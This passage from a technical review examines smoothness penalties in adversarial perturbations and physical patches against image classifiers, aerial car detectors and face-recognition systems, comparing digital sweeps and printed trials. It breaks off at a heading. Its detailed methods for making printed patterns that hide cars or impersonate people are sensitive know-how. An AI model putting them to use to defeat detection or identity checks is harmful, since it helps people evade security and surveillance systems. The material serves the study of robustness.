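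The constraint costs little until it becomes very tight. Guo and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, a white-box method that looks for a small successful perturbation, at several values of r:

| Fraction of frequencies kept (r) | Free values | Attack success | Mean squared change, relative to no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no limit) | 150,528 | 100% | 1 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 2.5 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 5.8 |
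| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 5.6 |

All of these perturbations were too faint to notice and were given to the model directly as digital files. The figures therefore measure only the drawback of removing fine detail, not the benefit when a perturbation is printed.

A frequency limit also rules out crisp borders. A sudden step from one colour to another needs waves of every length, and without the short ones it becomes a ramp with ripples on both sides. If a low-frequency perturbation pushes some pixels above 1 or below 0, the software has to clip them, and clipping each pixel separately puts sharp edges back into the perturbation.

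### The smallest smooth perturbation

Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, in *SmoothFool*, deal with clipping as part of a method that looks for the smallest smooth perturbation that changes a classifier's answer. They write the problem as

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_2+\lambda\,\Omega(\delta),\qquad \Omega(\delta)=\|\delta-\delta*b\|_2^2$$

where x + δ must receive a different label from x and must contain only valid colours. Here δ ∗ b is the perturbation after a blur b, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The roughness Ω is the energy of whatever the blur removes. TV compares only adjacent pixels, but here the designer can choose the scale, because a wider blur makes coarser detail count as rough.

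The problem as written contains a penalty, but the algorithm imposes smoothness directly by blurring every step:

1. An existing attack, DeepFool, finds a nearby image x_p that the classifier gets wrong.
2. The gradient at x_p gives the direction w that crosses most directly from the correct class into the wrong one.
3. A Gaussian filter blurs w into a smooth direction w̃.
4. The image moves along w̃ until it reaches a flat approximation of the boundary between the two classes.
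5. If the label has not changed, the procedure starts again from the new image.

The fourth step uses

$$\delta=\frac{w^{\top}(x_p-x)}{w^{\top}\tilde w}\;\tilde w$$

When blurring removes most of w, the denominator is small and the step becomes long. Suppose the filter keeps the low frequencies intact and removes the rest, and the low frequencies hold a share s of the squared length of w. The smooth step must then be 1/√s times as long as the unsmoothed one, or five times as long if s is 4%. Dabouei and colleagues observe that the gradients of neural networks have a high-frequency structure, and that the smooth steps often leave the valid colour range as a result.

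Their clipping method brings such a perturbation back into range by marking the pixels that are too bright or too dark, blurring these marks with the same filter, and subtracting a multiple of the blurred marks from the perturbation. It repeats this until every pixel is valid. The blur spreads the change over the surrounding pixels, so the correction doesn't leave a hard edge.

A wider blur gives smoother perturbations but weakens the attack. Over several rounds, the total roughness can't exceed the square of the number of rounds times the roughness of the roughest step.

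Ω still falls when a perturbation's contrast is reduced. When measuring smoothness, Dabouei and colleagues therefore also divide Ω by the perturbation's total energy, ‖δ‖², which gives the share of the pattern that is rough regardless of contrast. They smooth only the perturbation, because smoothing the whole altered image would destroy its structure. An altered image of a textured surface thus keeps its texture, and a printed copy would have to reproduce that texture too.

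### Larger building blocks

A designer who wants crisp borders can optimise a small pattern and enlarge it. For example, the optimiser might control a pattern of 30 by 30 pixels, with the software copying each pixel into a 10 by 10 block before pasting the patch into an image. The full patch then has 270,000 colour values, but only 2,700 are free. The gradient for each small pixel is the sum of the gradients over its block. If the attack would benefit from lightening one half of a block and darkening the other, the gradients from the two halves cancel and the block doesn't change.

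Unlike a frequency limit, building the pattern from uniform blocks allows borders of any contrast, but only along the grid lines. A diagonal border becomes a staircase, and no shape can be narrower than a block. Interpolating between blocks removes the staircase but turns every border into a ramp about one block wide. The designer also has to set the block size in advance by guessing how coarse the pattern should be.

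Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, replace the squares with superpixels, regions of neighbouring pixels that share one colour. They use a clustering algorithm called SLIC, which measures how far a pixel is from the centre of a region in both position and colour:

$$D=\sqrt{\omega D_s^2+D_c^2}$$

D_s is the distance in position, D_c is the distance in colour, and ω sets the importance of position. SLIC assigns each pixel to a nearby region, recomputes the centres and repeats. The software then fills each region with its average colour. Earlier attacks ran SLIC once, before the optimisation, but Bagley and colleagues run it during the optimisation, so the detector always receives flat regions and their shapes can change.

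Gradients can't pass through the clustering directly, because a pixel's assignment jumps from one region to another. Bagley and colleagues assume that a very small colour change leaves every pixel in its region, so within one step the clustering just averages the colours in each region. In a region of 20 pixels, raising one pixel by 0.2 raises the painted colour of the whole region by 0.01.

Going backwards, every underlying pixel receives the average of the detector's gradients over its region. If four pixels form a region and their gradients are 3, −1, −1 and −1, the average is zero and the region keeps its colour. In matrix form, the derivative of the painted patch with respect to the underlying one is

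$$\frac{\partial \hat{C}}{\partial C}=A\,\Gamma A^{\top}$$

A records which region each pixel belongs to, and Γ contains the reciprocal of each region's size. Bagley and colleagues derive this with the implicit function theorem, which gives the derivative of a solution from the equation it satisfies. Here, that equation only sets each region's centre to the mean of its pixels, so the theorem gives plain averaging.

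The borders move indirectly. The underlying patch keeps its uneven pixels, and each update shifts the average colours of the regions. When SLIC runs again, a pixel near a border may be closer to the neighbouring region and join it. But the gradient carries no information about how moving a border would affect the detector. Bagley and colleagues tested these gradients by using them to alter a picture until its clustered version resembled a chosen target, which worked well. This shows that the gradients can reduce a loss, but not that they find the best borders.

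Bagley and colleagues contrast their sharp regions with TV, which they say produces only smooth gradients of colour. This description fits squared TV better than the isotropic TV they use, which gives a jump and a ramp the same penalty. A clearer difference is that TV penalises each border in proportion to its length and contrast, while superpixels don't penalise borders at all.

Attacks were weak with fewer than about 1,000 superpixels, improved sharply around that number and did not improve further with more. Clustering a patch after ordinary optimisation brought no benefit, so the detector has to be given the clustered patch while the colours are still being optimised.

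The two patches that Bagley and colleagues tested most had 3,600 and 4,000 regions. A square patch with 4,000 regions is about 63 regions wide, so the camera starts to mix neighbouring regions once the patch is less than 63 pixels wide in the photograph. The distance formula also sets no minimum width, so a region can be a thin strip that vanishes while the patch is still much wider than that.

### The finest detail the camera can record

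With enlargement, superpixels or a frequency limit, the designer still has to decide how coarse the pattern should be. Shrestha and colleagues calculate this from the camera's view. They divide the pattern into small squares, or texels, and compute how many texels fall within one image pixel in each direction:

$$\rho=\frac{Rg}{s}$$

R is the number of texels along one side of the decal, s the length of that side in metres, and g the width of ground that one image pixel covers. For their two-metre decal of 256 texels a side, at 0.056 m per image pixel, this gives

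$$\rho=\frac{256\times0.056}{2.0}\approx7.17$$

The camera can therefore record only about 2% as many separate colours as the optimiser could choose, roughly 1,275 against 65,536.

A camera also needs at least two pixels to record each cycle of a repeating pattern. The shortest cycle it can record here is 14.3 texels (11.2 cm), which means light and dark stripes 5.6 cm wide. Finer stripes either disappear or show up as false, coarser ones. Because each pixel averages the light it receives, a smooth wave at this limit keeps at most 64% of its contrast, and none if its peaks fall on the borders between pixels. A wave twice as long keeps up to 90%. Isolated details fade more gradually as they get smaller. A black line one texel wide on a white area would darken a row of pixels by about 14%.

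Doubling R wouldn't make more detail visible, because the number of image pixels across the decal, s/g, would stay the same. Only a larger decal, a lower flight or a sharper camera would help.

Shrestha and colleagues impose the limit by blurring the decal with a Gaussian filter, whose width depends on ρ, before pasting it into the image. A Gaussian weakens fine detail gradually, so how much detail survives depends on how ρ is converted to a filter width. The shortest recordable wave keeps 29% of its contrast if the filter's standard deviation is ρ/2, but less than 1% if it is ρ.

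In Guo and colleagues' notation, the limit keeps a fraction r = 1/ρ, or 0.14, of the frequencies in each direction. This is close to the 1/8 they favour, but the two fractions apply to different images. Guo and colleagues limit the detail in the model's input, so the model receives a smooth change. Shrestha and colleagues remove only detail the camera couldn't have recorded, so the 36 pixels across the decal may still differ sharply from one another.

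TV does not account for camera distance in this way, but any given ρ is correct for only one distance. Across the frames in the simulated data, one image pixel covers between 0.028 and 0.254 m, with a median of 0.075 m, so ρ for the same decal ranges from 3.6 to 32.5. A decal filtered for 0.056 m still contains detail that is lost in more than half of these frames, and it lacks detail that the closest cameras could record. The formula also accounts only for the pixel grid, although lens blur and compression remove further detail.

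### Two patterns under each rule

Two simple patterns on a grey patch of 64 by 64 pixels make the differences concrete. In the two-colour design, the left half has a value of 0.2 and the right half 0.8. In the fine noise, each pixel is randomly either 0.47 or 0.53, which is about 8 steps out of 255 from mid-grey. The penalties, added up over the patch, are:

| Penalty | Two-colour design | Fine noise |
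|---|---|---|
| Plain isotropic TV | 38 | about 207 |
| Thresholded TV, with reference 0.5 and τ = 0.1 | 38 | 0 |
| Anchored TV, with the same design as anchor | 0.1 | about 204 |
| Squared TV | 23 | about 15 |
| Spread below a floor of 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Blur-based roughness Ω, with a blur of 2 pixels | about 10 | about 3.5 |

Plain TV penalises the noise over five times as heavily as the design, and anchored TV about two thousand times. Thresholded TV reverses the order because every noisy pixel stays within τ of the mid-grey reference. This reversal depends entirely on the choice of reference. If the reference is 0.2 instead of 0.5, the design has zero penalty because its left half stays at the reference, and the noise receives the full penalty of 207.

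The noise also scores as smoother under squared TV and Ω, in their case because both square the differences. Dividing Ω by the total energy of the change from mid-grey reverses the result, because only about 3% of the design is rough, compared with 94% of the noise.

The constraints alter the patterns:

| Constraint | Two-colour design | Contrast left in the noise |
|---|---|---|
| DCT with r = 1/8 | border spreads over about 16 pixels, with ripples reaching 0.15 and 0.85 | about 13% |
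| 8 by 8 colours, enlarged in blocks | unchanged | about 13% |
| 64 compact superpixels | unchanged | about 13% |
| Band limit with ρ = 8 and a Gaussian of ρ/2 | border becomes a ramp about 10 pixels wide | about 7% |

The blocks leave the design unchanged only because its border lies on a grid line, whereas superpixels can follow the border wherever it lies. The superpixel figure for the noise is based on the assumption that position matters more than colour in the clustering. If colour dominates, SLIC can group lighter pixels separately from darker ones, and more of the noise survives.

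"Smooth" therefore has at least three meanings. It can mean having few edges, as with superpixels and, roughly, plain TV. The two-colour design is very smooth in this sense, although its one border is abrupt. It can mean having weak edges, as with squared TV, under which faint noise can count as smoother than the design. Or it can mean having no fine detail, as with the DCT and the band limit, which remove most of the noise and keep the two halves but soften the line between them.

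Avoiding fine detail matters most for a pattern that must still work when photographed. If faint noise is allowed, the optimiser can rely on detail that the camera won't capture. Banning sharp borders gains little at this step, because the camera blurs them over only one or two of its own pixels.

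## Digital experiments that vary the smoothness term

The simplest way to measure a smoothness penalty's effect is to optimise the same patch several times, changing only the penalty weight, and paste each result into test images. No printer or camera is involved, so any benefit must come from the optimisation or from the software that pastes and resizes the patch. A sweep published in 2026 found that a moderate penalty made the attack much stronger, although in principle, as explained earlier, the penalty should only weaken the attack in this setting.

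### Seven weights on an aerial detector

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, optimised patterns that hide cars from a detector in overhead images. They trained the detector, YOLOv3, on ordinary photographs and then fine-tuned it on more than 25,000 overhead images of cars. As in the attack by Thys and colleagues, the loss was the highest object score (or objectness) in the image plus two weighted penalties, here 0.01 times the non-printability score and γ times TV. For the sweep, they arranged three strips of 400 by 25 pixels on the ground around the car and varied only γ.

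During the optimisation, the researchers randomly changed the size, angle, brightness and contrast of the strips. They also applied one of seven weather settings to the whole image: brightening, darkening, snow, rain, fog, autumn colours or no change. The software then shrank the image to 256 by 256 pixels and passed it to the detector.

They scored each patch by its average objectness reduction rate (AORR), a measure from Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, whose scenes and loss they share:

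$$\mathrm{AORR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{E_j}\sum_{l=1}^{E_j}\frac{s_{jl}-\hat s_{jl}}{s_{jl}}$$

N is the number of test images, and E_j is the number of cars detected in clean image j. The objectness of car l is s without the patch and ŝ with it. Both papers print 1/E_j in front of both sums, where it has no definite value, so the form given here is probably the intended one. Du and colleagues find ŝ by lowering the detection threshold almost to zero and taking the highest-scoring box that sufficiently overlaps the original one. A hidden car therefore still counts, with a score near zero.

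| TV weight γ | AORR, unaltered test images | Difference from weight 0, in points | AORR, test images with weather effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.18% | 0 | 36.76% |
| 1.0 | 80.79% | +47.61 | 71.32% |
| 2.5 | 79.37% | +46.19 | 71.80% |
| 4.0 | 76.23% | +43.05 | 69.17% |
| 5.5 | 72.54% | +39.36 | 66.72% |
| 20 | 53.52% | +20.34 | 56.26% |
| 40 | 47.19% | +14.01 | 53.23% |
| Random strips, not optimised | 20.65% | −12.53 | 10.73% |

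If a car's objectness score falls from 0.9 to 0.6, it has dropped by 33% but is still above a detection threshold of 0.5. An 80% reduction would lower it to 0.18, and the car would not be detected. But AORR is an average, so a value of 33% could also mean that one car in three loses its entire score and the others keep theirs.

With a smoothness weight of 0, the optimised strips were only about 12.5 points better than random ones on unaltered images. The best weight was 1.0 on unaltered images and 2.5 with weather effects, but the differences are too small to choose between them. Woo and Lee preferred 2.5 partly because of how the strips looked.

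At weight 40, at the upper end of the table, the strips were almost a single colour but still reduced objectness by nearly half, far more than random strips did. A plain coloured border around a car therefore accounts for much of the measured effect, and the pattern inside the strips adds at most about 34 points.

Woo and Lee did not repeat the sweep with mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure of how well a detector finds objects and places boxes around them. They do report mAP for their main patches, and those results show that it can rank attacks differently from AORR. For patches on car roofs, training without weather effects gave an AORR of 72.59% and an mAP of 5.98%, down from 56.22% on clean images. Training with weather effects gave a lower AORR (53.76%) and a lower mAP (4.10%), so the attack looks weaker by AORR but stronger by mAP. The strips at weights 20 and 40 might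 therefore still hide many cars.

Du and colleagues write total variation as a sum over all pixels, but a summed penalty with a weight of 1.0 would flatten the strip completely. Woo and Lee describe varied, detailed patterns at low weights, so their software probably averages the differences between neighboring pixels instead of summing them. Their weights apply only to penalties computed the same way.

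### Why removing the penalty might hurt

Nobody printed or photographed the strips in the sweep, so physical instability can't explain the poor result at weight 0. Woo and Lee nevertheless attribute that result to the patch lacking the regularity needed for stable physical use.

Overfitting is one possible explanation. Without a penalty, the optimiser could have produced detail that worked on the training images but not on new ones. If Woo and Lee used the same split as Du and colleagues, they had 780 training images and 63 test images, all of the same street. The random transformations and the similarity between the two sets make severe overfitting less likely.

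*Ti-Patch* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of the size of this effect on a different kind of model, one that rates picture quality from 0 to 100. It optimised patches to raise the model's score. Without penalties, the patch raised the score by 17.44 points on the training pictures and 16.07 on new ones. With penalties on both TV and unprintable colours, the increases were 15.44 and 15.50. The penalties closed the gap between training and new pictures, but the unpenalised patch still did slightly better on the new ones. When training included random brightness changes, there was practically no gap with or without the penalties, and the penalties barely reduced the increase on new pictures (from 16.46 to 16.39). Since the two penalties changed together, the experiment does not isolate the effect of TV. It does suggest that ordinary overfitting accounts for a point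 or two on this scale, whereas Woo and Lee's drop was nearly 48 percentage points on theirs.

Resizing could make overfitting much worse. Suppose the 256-pixel image shows 25 metres of street. A strip 3.2 metres long then covers about 33 by 2 pixels, and each of these corresponds to a block of about 12 by 12 pixels in the original pattern. The consequences depend on how the software shrinks the pattern:

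- If it averages each block, all 144 pixels receive nearly the same gradient and move together. Any noise left from the random start averages out, in training and in testing alike. The strip without a penalty should then work about as well as the others.
- If it reads only one pixel per block, each placement of the strip updates only one pixel in 144. In one pass over 780 images with one car each, a given pixel would receive a gradient only about five times, so its colour would depend on very few images. In a test image, the software might then read neighbouring pixels with unrelated colours.

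TV would help in the second case by pulling neighbouring pixels towards the same colour, so it would matter less which pixel the software reads. Woo and Lee do not specify the resizing method, but they could test this explanation by optimising a strip with far fewer pixels and no TV term. If that strip worked well, the excess resolution would have been the problem.

The optimiser may also have failed to find a good pattern. Woo and Lee suggest that weather effects make the gradients less consistent from one step to the next. At a TV weight of 2.5, strips optimised without weather effects reached 85.51%, and those optimised with them reached 79.37%. A smoothness term might steady the search, but Woo and Lee ran the sweep only with weather effects, so the large benefit of TV may not exist without them.

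Finally, the result at weight 0 could be an unlucky run. Woo and Lee give one value for each weight and no error bars. Some evidence about ordinary variation comes from comparing them with Du and colleagues, who optimised several of the same patch types with the same weights:

| Patch, TV weight 2.5, unaltered test images | Du and colleagues | Woo and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Roof, no weather effects in training | 71.2% | 72.59% |
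| Roof, weather effects in training | 60.2% | 53.76% |
| Strips around the car, no weather effects in training | 81.4% | 85.51% |

The largest difference is about 6 points, although two groups trained the detectors and wrote the software separately. A difference of 48 points is therefore unlikely to be ordinary variation. But every patch in this comparison used TV, and runs without it could be much less stable.

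The sweep does not rule out overfitting, resizing or failed optimisation as explanations. The score on the training images would help distinguish them, because an overfitted strip would score well on those images and a badly optimised one would not. Woo and Lee do not report that score, and they show the strips for weights 1.0, 5.5 and 40 but not for 0. They also did not test any weight between 0 and 1.0, so a very small penalty might have been enough.

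### Superpixels with and without TV

Bagley and colleagues found no such benefit from TV in their superpixel patches, which hide people from YOLOv2. They varied the number of superpixels from 500 to 4,000 in steps of 100, tried three settings for how strongly position affects the clustering, and set the TV weight to either 0 or 2.5. All runs used the same random seed. The average objectness score was about the same with TV as without it.

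The number of superpixels mattered much more. Attacks were weak below about 1,000 regions and stopped improving above that number. Using too few regions presumably has the same effect as a very high TV weight, since both leave the pattern too simple to fool the detector.

The clustering may already provide the smoothness that TV is meant to add. The pixels of a superpixel share one colour and one averaged gradient, so isolated noise can't reach the detector, and even a pixel that the resizing software skips is updated with the rest of its superpixel. If TV helped Woo and Lee by tying neighbouring pixels together, it would add little here.

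It is equally possible that TV never mattered much for this detector and these images. Deciding between the two explanations would require optimising an ordinary patch, without superpixels, in the same way but with the TV weight at 0. The ordinary patches that Bagley and colleagues compare with their method all have a TV term. Their comparison of averages also pools all the superpixel counts, so TV could help at some counts and hurt at others without changing the overall mean.

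Their results also indicate how much a single run can vary. Two patches differed only in their number of superpixels. The detector's average precision, measured against its own detections on clean images, was 22.23% with 4,000 superpixels and 16.28% with 3,600, although the sweep had shown no trend in this range. It was 24.97% with the ordinary patch of Thys and colleagues. So the advantage of superpixels in this digital test, between 3 and 9 points, is not much larger than the 6-point difference between two nearly identical superpixel patches.

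### Further sweeps from 2026

*CAAP* varied the TV weight in an attack on palmprint recognition. The average success rate over several models was highest at a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁵. At higher weights it fluctuated and occasionally collapsed, mostly because of one model, CO3Net. If smoothing simply removed useful detail, it would more naturally produce a steady decline like the one in Woo and Lee's table, so the fluctuations suggest unstable optimisation. They also show that an average over models can hide which of them is sensitive to the weight.

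*TRAP* (2026) attacks models that control a robot from camera images and write out intermediate reasoning steps. Raising the TV weight from 0.5 to 100 reduced the share of high-frequency content in the patch by 98.7%, and *TRAP* reports that the patches remained effective. In Woo and Lee's experiments, raising the weight from 2.5 to 20 weakened the attack by 26 points. The two attacks have different losses and very different targets, so they can be expected to tolerate different amounts of smoothing, and a weight that keeps one attack effective is almost no guide to what another will tolerate.

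*From Pixels to Reality* (2026) includes a version of its face-recognition attack without a TV term. The reasoning is that a phone screen displays the patch, so smoothness matters less than in print, and removing the term gives the pattern more expressive power. This assumes that TV only restricts the optimiser. Woo and Lee's result at weight 0 is a counterexample if it holds in repeated runs.

### Smooth perturbations against defended models

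Interest in smooth perturbations also came from digital attacks on models with defences. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) limited the frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, as Guo and colleagues did, but compared four choices: keeping only the lowest frequencies, the highest, a middle band or a random selection. In one setting, each choice kept about 18% of the coefficients for an image of 299 by 299 pixels. The number kept was always equal across the four, so any difference between them had to come from which frequencies remained.

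The attacks used 1,000 images and an l_∞ budget of 16/255, or 32/255 when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label. The defended classifier's training included adversarial images. Further tests put four filters in front of it, taken from the best defences in a 2017 competition: a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, geometric changes such as rotation and zoom, and median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its surroundings.

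Low frequencies consistently worked best of the four choices. Against the defended models, they usually also beat an attack with no frequency limit. These models were roughly as vulnerable to smooth perturbations as an undefended one. The four filters added almost no protection, and the smooth attack succeeded as often with the competition's winning denoiser as without it. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defences relied on adversarial perturbations being fine-grained. They obtained similar results when they blurred the perturbation, or shrank and re-enlarged it, instead of limiting its frequencies.

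Against an undefended classifier, however, the limit made the attack weaker, as expected when an attack has fewer options. Woo and Lee's detector was also undefended, which makes their result more puzzling. On the adversarially trained model, the limit helped a one-step untargeted attack but not a ten-step one, so a smoothness constraint can compensate for a short or inefficient search. This could explain Woo and Lee's result if their optimiser made little progress without TV, though they attacked a different kind of model.

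The benefit also disappeared on very small images. On 32 by 32 pixel images, the white-box attack on an adversarially trained model succeeded 54.6% of the time with all frequencies, 37.0% when limited to the lowest 8 in each direction, and 26.5% when limited to the lowest 4. Images this small have too little range between coarse and fine detail for the limit to help.

The smooth perturbations were visible at 16/255, although people could still easily recognise what was in the pictures. Perturbations without a frequency limit were hard to see even at 32/255, so the same l_∞ budget allowed both visible and nearly invisible changes.

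Later work on face recognition confirms part of this for compression, but also finds a drawback to limiting perturbations to low frequencies. Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System*, found that JPEG compression mainly weakened frequencies above 50 on a scale from 1 to 112. When they removed one frequency at a time from the face images, recognition suffered most from losing those between about 1 and 20, but those between 20 and 40 also mattered. A strict low-frequency limit discards this middle band, even though it would largely survive compression. Zhang and colleagues report that such a limit helps against JPEG but can weaken the attack in other settings. They instead computed the perturbation using two models together, one more sensitive to low frequencies and the other to middle frequencies.

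These experiments tested faint changes spread over the whole image, and there is less evidence about how filters affect patches. The same reasoning should still apply, because a blur or a denoiser removes little from a broad area of one colour. Bagley and colleagues also cite earlier work by Dong and colleagues, who changed an image in uniform superpixels and found that their attack on a classifier withstood defences based on image processing. But a patch can be far stronger than 16/255, so even a rough one may keep enough contrast after filtering to work. A direct test would be to filter the images from a TV sweep and compare how much each patch loses.

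Some newer defences do not depend on filtering. Woo and Lee point to a 2024 method by Jing and colleagues that locates patches and removes them without knowing how the attacker made them. Smoothness offers no obvious protection against this method, because it removes the whole region, not just its fine detail.

### What pasted patterns cannot show

Tests that paste patches into images digitally omit ink spread, the lens and the camera's processing. A digital sweep of the smoothness weight can therefore show how much a given weight weakens the attack, or whether it helps the optimiser, but not how much more of the pattern it preserves in print.

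The best weight for a printed patch could well be higher than the best weight for a digital one. In Woo and Lee's sweep, raising the weight from 1.0 to 4.0 weakened the attack by less than 5 points. The higher weight would be better overall if the smoother strips lost 10 points less in printing and photography, but worse if they lost only 2 points less. Leonenkova and colleagues caution that the ranking of their patches in digital tests may change considerably in front of a camera. Woo and Lee's preferred placement does change, from strips around the car in the digital tests to a patch on the roof in the printed results. To find the best weight for print, researchers have to repeat the sweep with physical patterns, as *CBA* (2023) did with weights from 0 to 150 in a scaled-down scene with aircraft.

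## Experiments that print or display the pattern and photograph it

The most direct test of a smoothness penalty is to optimise patterns with and without it, photograph both kinds and compare how often they fool the model. The physical sweep in *CBA* did this. Most other physical trials use the same penalty for every pattern, so they can show that a smooth pattern works but not that a rougher one would have done worse.

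Of the five sets of trials below, only two vary the TV penalty:

| Trials | Pattern shown on | Camera distance | Size | TV penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues | paper eyeglass frames | one fixed distance | 3 wearers, 30 to 50 photographs per session | same weight in every frame |
| Singh and colleagues | printed portraits | about 15 cm | 800 prints, about 20 photographs of each | none, plain or thresholded |
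| Du and colleagues | paper on or around cars | 40 m and 60 m | 3 cars, 7,351 video frames | same weight in every patch |
| Bagley and colleagues | flat screen on cardboard figures | 2 to 9 m | 6 figures, many angles | same weight in every patch |
| *From Pixels to Reality* | phone screen | not stated | 5 volunteers, 125 trials per method | with and without |

### Printed eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues used TV to make their frames easier for a camera to capture and more natural-looking. They printed the frames on glossy photo paper with an ordinary inkjet printer, an Epson XP-830, and stuck them to real glasses. Printing cost about $0.22 a pair. Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows, standing at a fixed distance from a Canon T4i camera and changing their pose slightly between photographs.

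The researchers tested two face-recognition models, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Without the frames, both models had correctly identified the three wearers in every photograph. In a dodging attack, the wearer wants the model to give any wrong name. In an impersonation attack, the wearer wants it to give a particular wrong name, which the researchers picked at random.

| Wearer | Dodging, 10-person model | Dodging, 143-person model | Impersonation, 10-person model | Impersonation, 143-person model |
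|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 87.87% | 100% |
| B | 97.22% | 100% | 88.00% | 16.22% |
| C | 80.00% (larger frames) | 100% | 16.13% | 100% |

Wearer C's first pair of frames never fooled the 10-person model. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the model associated glasses with him, since he was the only person in its training photographs who wore them. Frames that covered 10% of the image instead of about 6% raised his success rate to 80%.

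Impersonation succeeded less often when the model had to reach a minimum confidence before naming anyone. The rates of 87.87% and 88.00% in the table fell to 48.48% and 75.00%, and the two rates near 16% fell to zero.

Every frame had the same TV weight and came from the same printer, yet impersonation success rates ranged from 16% to 100%. The combination of wearer, target and model evidently matters a great deal. A test of the smoothness penalty would have to use the same combinations with and without it, or differences between combinations could easily hide the penalty's effect.

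In the digital tests, altered frames succeeded in every attempt against these two models, for both dodging and impersonation. The printed impersonations succeeded 68% of the time on average. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of printing, because the digital attacks apparently used only the attack loss and altered one photograph at a time. The printed frames had to work on a set of photographs and satisfy the TV and colour penalties.

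Sharif and colleagues did not print any of these frames without the TV term for comparison. In 2019, they reported that frames generated by their neural network, trained on pictures of real glasses, were more physically robust than those from earlier approaches. An explicit TV term may therefore be unnecessary if something else keeps the pattern plausible. But the two methods differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness either.

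### Three penalties on printed portraits

Singh and colleagues compared patterns made with no smoothness penalty, with plain TV, and with their thresholded TV, which ignores pixels that are still close to a reference value. Each pattern covered the eyeglass region of a portrait and was meant to make a face-recognition model match the portrait to someone else.

The researchers printed the whole portrait, as if someone were submitting a photo for an identity document. Nobody wore the pattern, so it stayed flat and in exactly the right place on the face. This makes the test easier for the attacker than the one with real glasses.

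The experiment tested 80 combinations of four attack algorithms, four settings for improving transfer to other models, and five kinds of pattern. Three kinds altered only the eyeglass region, one with no penalty, one with plain TV and one with thresholded TV. The other two also added faint changes to the rest of the face, one with plain TV and one with thresholded TV. For each combination, Singh and colleagues made 100 digital examples and printed 10. They photographed the prints at two brightness levels and under two colours of white light, moving the camera along an arc of about 45 degrees. They don't name the printer or the camera.

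Plain TV weakened the digital attacks. In white-box tests, patterns with thresholded TV succeeded about as often as patterns with no penalty, while those with plain TV succeeded less often. In black-box tests, thresholded TV was 2.88 times as successful as plain TV and 1.80 times as successful as no penalty, so plain TV reduced success by more than a third compared with no penalty. Woo and Lee, however, found that adding TV made the digital attack on their car detector much stronger.

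With printed portraits, the average success rate for thresholded TV was 1.17 times the baseline's in white-box tests and 1.97 times in black-box tests. Singh and colleagues describe the baseline only as "conventional techniques", but their discussion indicates that they mean plain TV. They chart the absolute success rates without giving the numbers. They also give no ratio between plain TV and no penalty for these tests, so the two multiples don't show whether using a smoothness penalty raised the success rate.

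They do give exact figures for a narrower question: how often a pattern that had already worked digitally still worked after printing. Columns A1 to A4 appear to be the four attack algorithms:

| Pattern | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothness penalty | 24.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 31.5% | 30.4% |
| Plain TV | 25.0% | 34.5% | 44.7% | 37.9% | 35.5% |
| Thresholded TV | 32.0% | 43.2% | 39.0% | 42.0% | 39.1% |
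| Plain TV, with faint changes to the rest of the face | 70.0% | 78.0% | 75.0% | 83.0% | 76.5% |
| Thresholded TV, with faint changes to the rest of the face | 83.0% | 89.0% | 71.0% | 83.8% | 81.7% |

Plain TV roughly halved the total variation of the patterns but raised their survival rate by only about 5 points on average, and most of that gain came from A3. The gain for the other three algorithms together was less than 3 points. Thresholded TV beat no penalty by 7 to 10.5 points in every column, although it did worse than plain TV in A3.

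Each average covers at most 160 prints, ten for each combination of four algorithms and four transfer settings. The roughly 20 photographs of each print add little independent information, because they show the same pattern on the same face. If each print counts as one observation, the standard error of the difference between two averages is about 5 points. The gain from plain TV could therefore easily be chance, and the gain from thresholded TV is suggestive at best. Using the same faces for every penalty would make the comparison more precise, but Singh and colleagues do not say whether they did.

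The survival rates may also favour TV because Singh and colleagues printed only portraits that had already fooled the model digitally. Some pairs of faces may be easier to confuse than others. If plain TV makes the attack fail on the hard pairs, the printed portraits will mostly show easy pairs, which would survive printing more often even if smoothness made no difference.

An attacker also has to count the patterns that fail before printing. Plain TV cut the black-box digital success rate to about 62% of its value without a penalty, but made patterns about 1.17 times as likely to survive printing. Multiplying these gives about 73% of the success rate without a penalty, so plain TV would be a net loss. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the survival rates hold for black-box models. By the same calculation, thresholded TV should beat plain TV by a factor of about 3.2 in black-box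 printed tests, well above the reported 1.97.

However, the test conditions may hide part of the benefit of smoothness. At 15 cm, a camera probably records each printed pixel with many of its own, so lens blur and the sensor's grid remove little detail. Singh and colleagues also discarded blurry photographs before the evaluation. Blur should weaken rough patterns the most, so keeping those photographs might have widened the gap between the penalties.

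The patterns with thresholded TV survived printing better than those with plain TV, although they were slightly rougher. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the looser penalty, which they say lets the optimisation reach a better solution. A pattern that fools the model by a wide margin can lose some of its effect in printing and still succeed. However, their listed parameter settings omit the penalty weight and the threshold, and a lower weight for plain TV might have brought the same benefit.

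Adding faint changes to the rest of the face had a much larger effect than any smoothness penalty. With plain TV, it raised survival from 35.5% to 76.5%. With thresholded TV, overall success in print was 2.39 times that of the conventional technique in white-box tests and 4.74 times in black-box tests. Singh and colleagues note that very small changes help only digitally and that larger ones are easier to see, but they don't state the size they used here. A separate test spread changes over the whole face, with three prints at each of seven l_∞ budgets, and found that success in print rose with the budget.

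### Patches on and around cars

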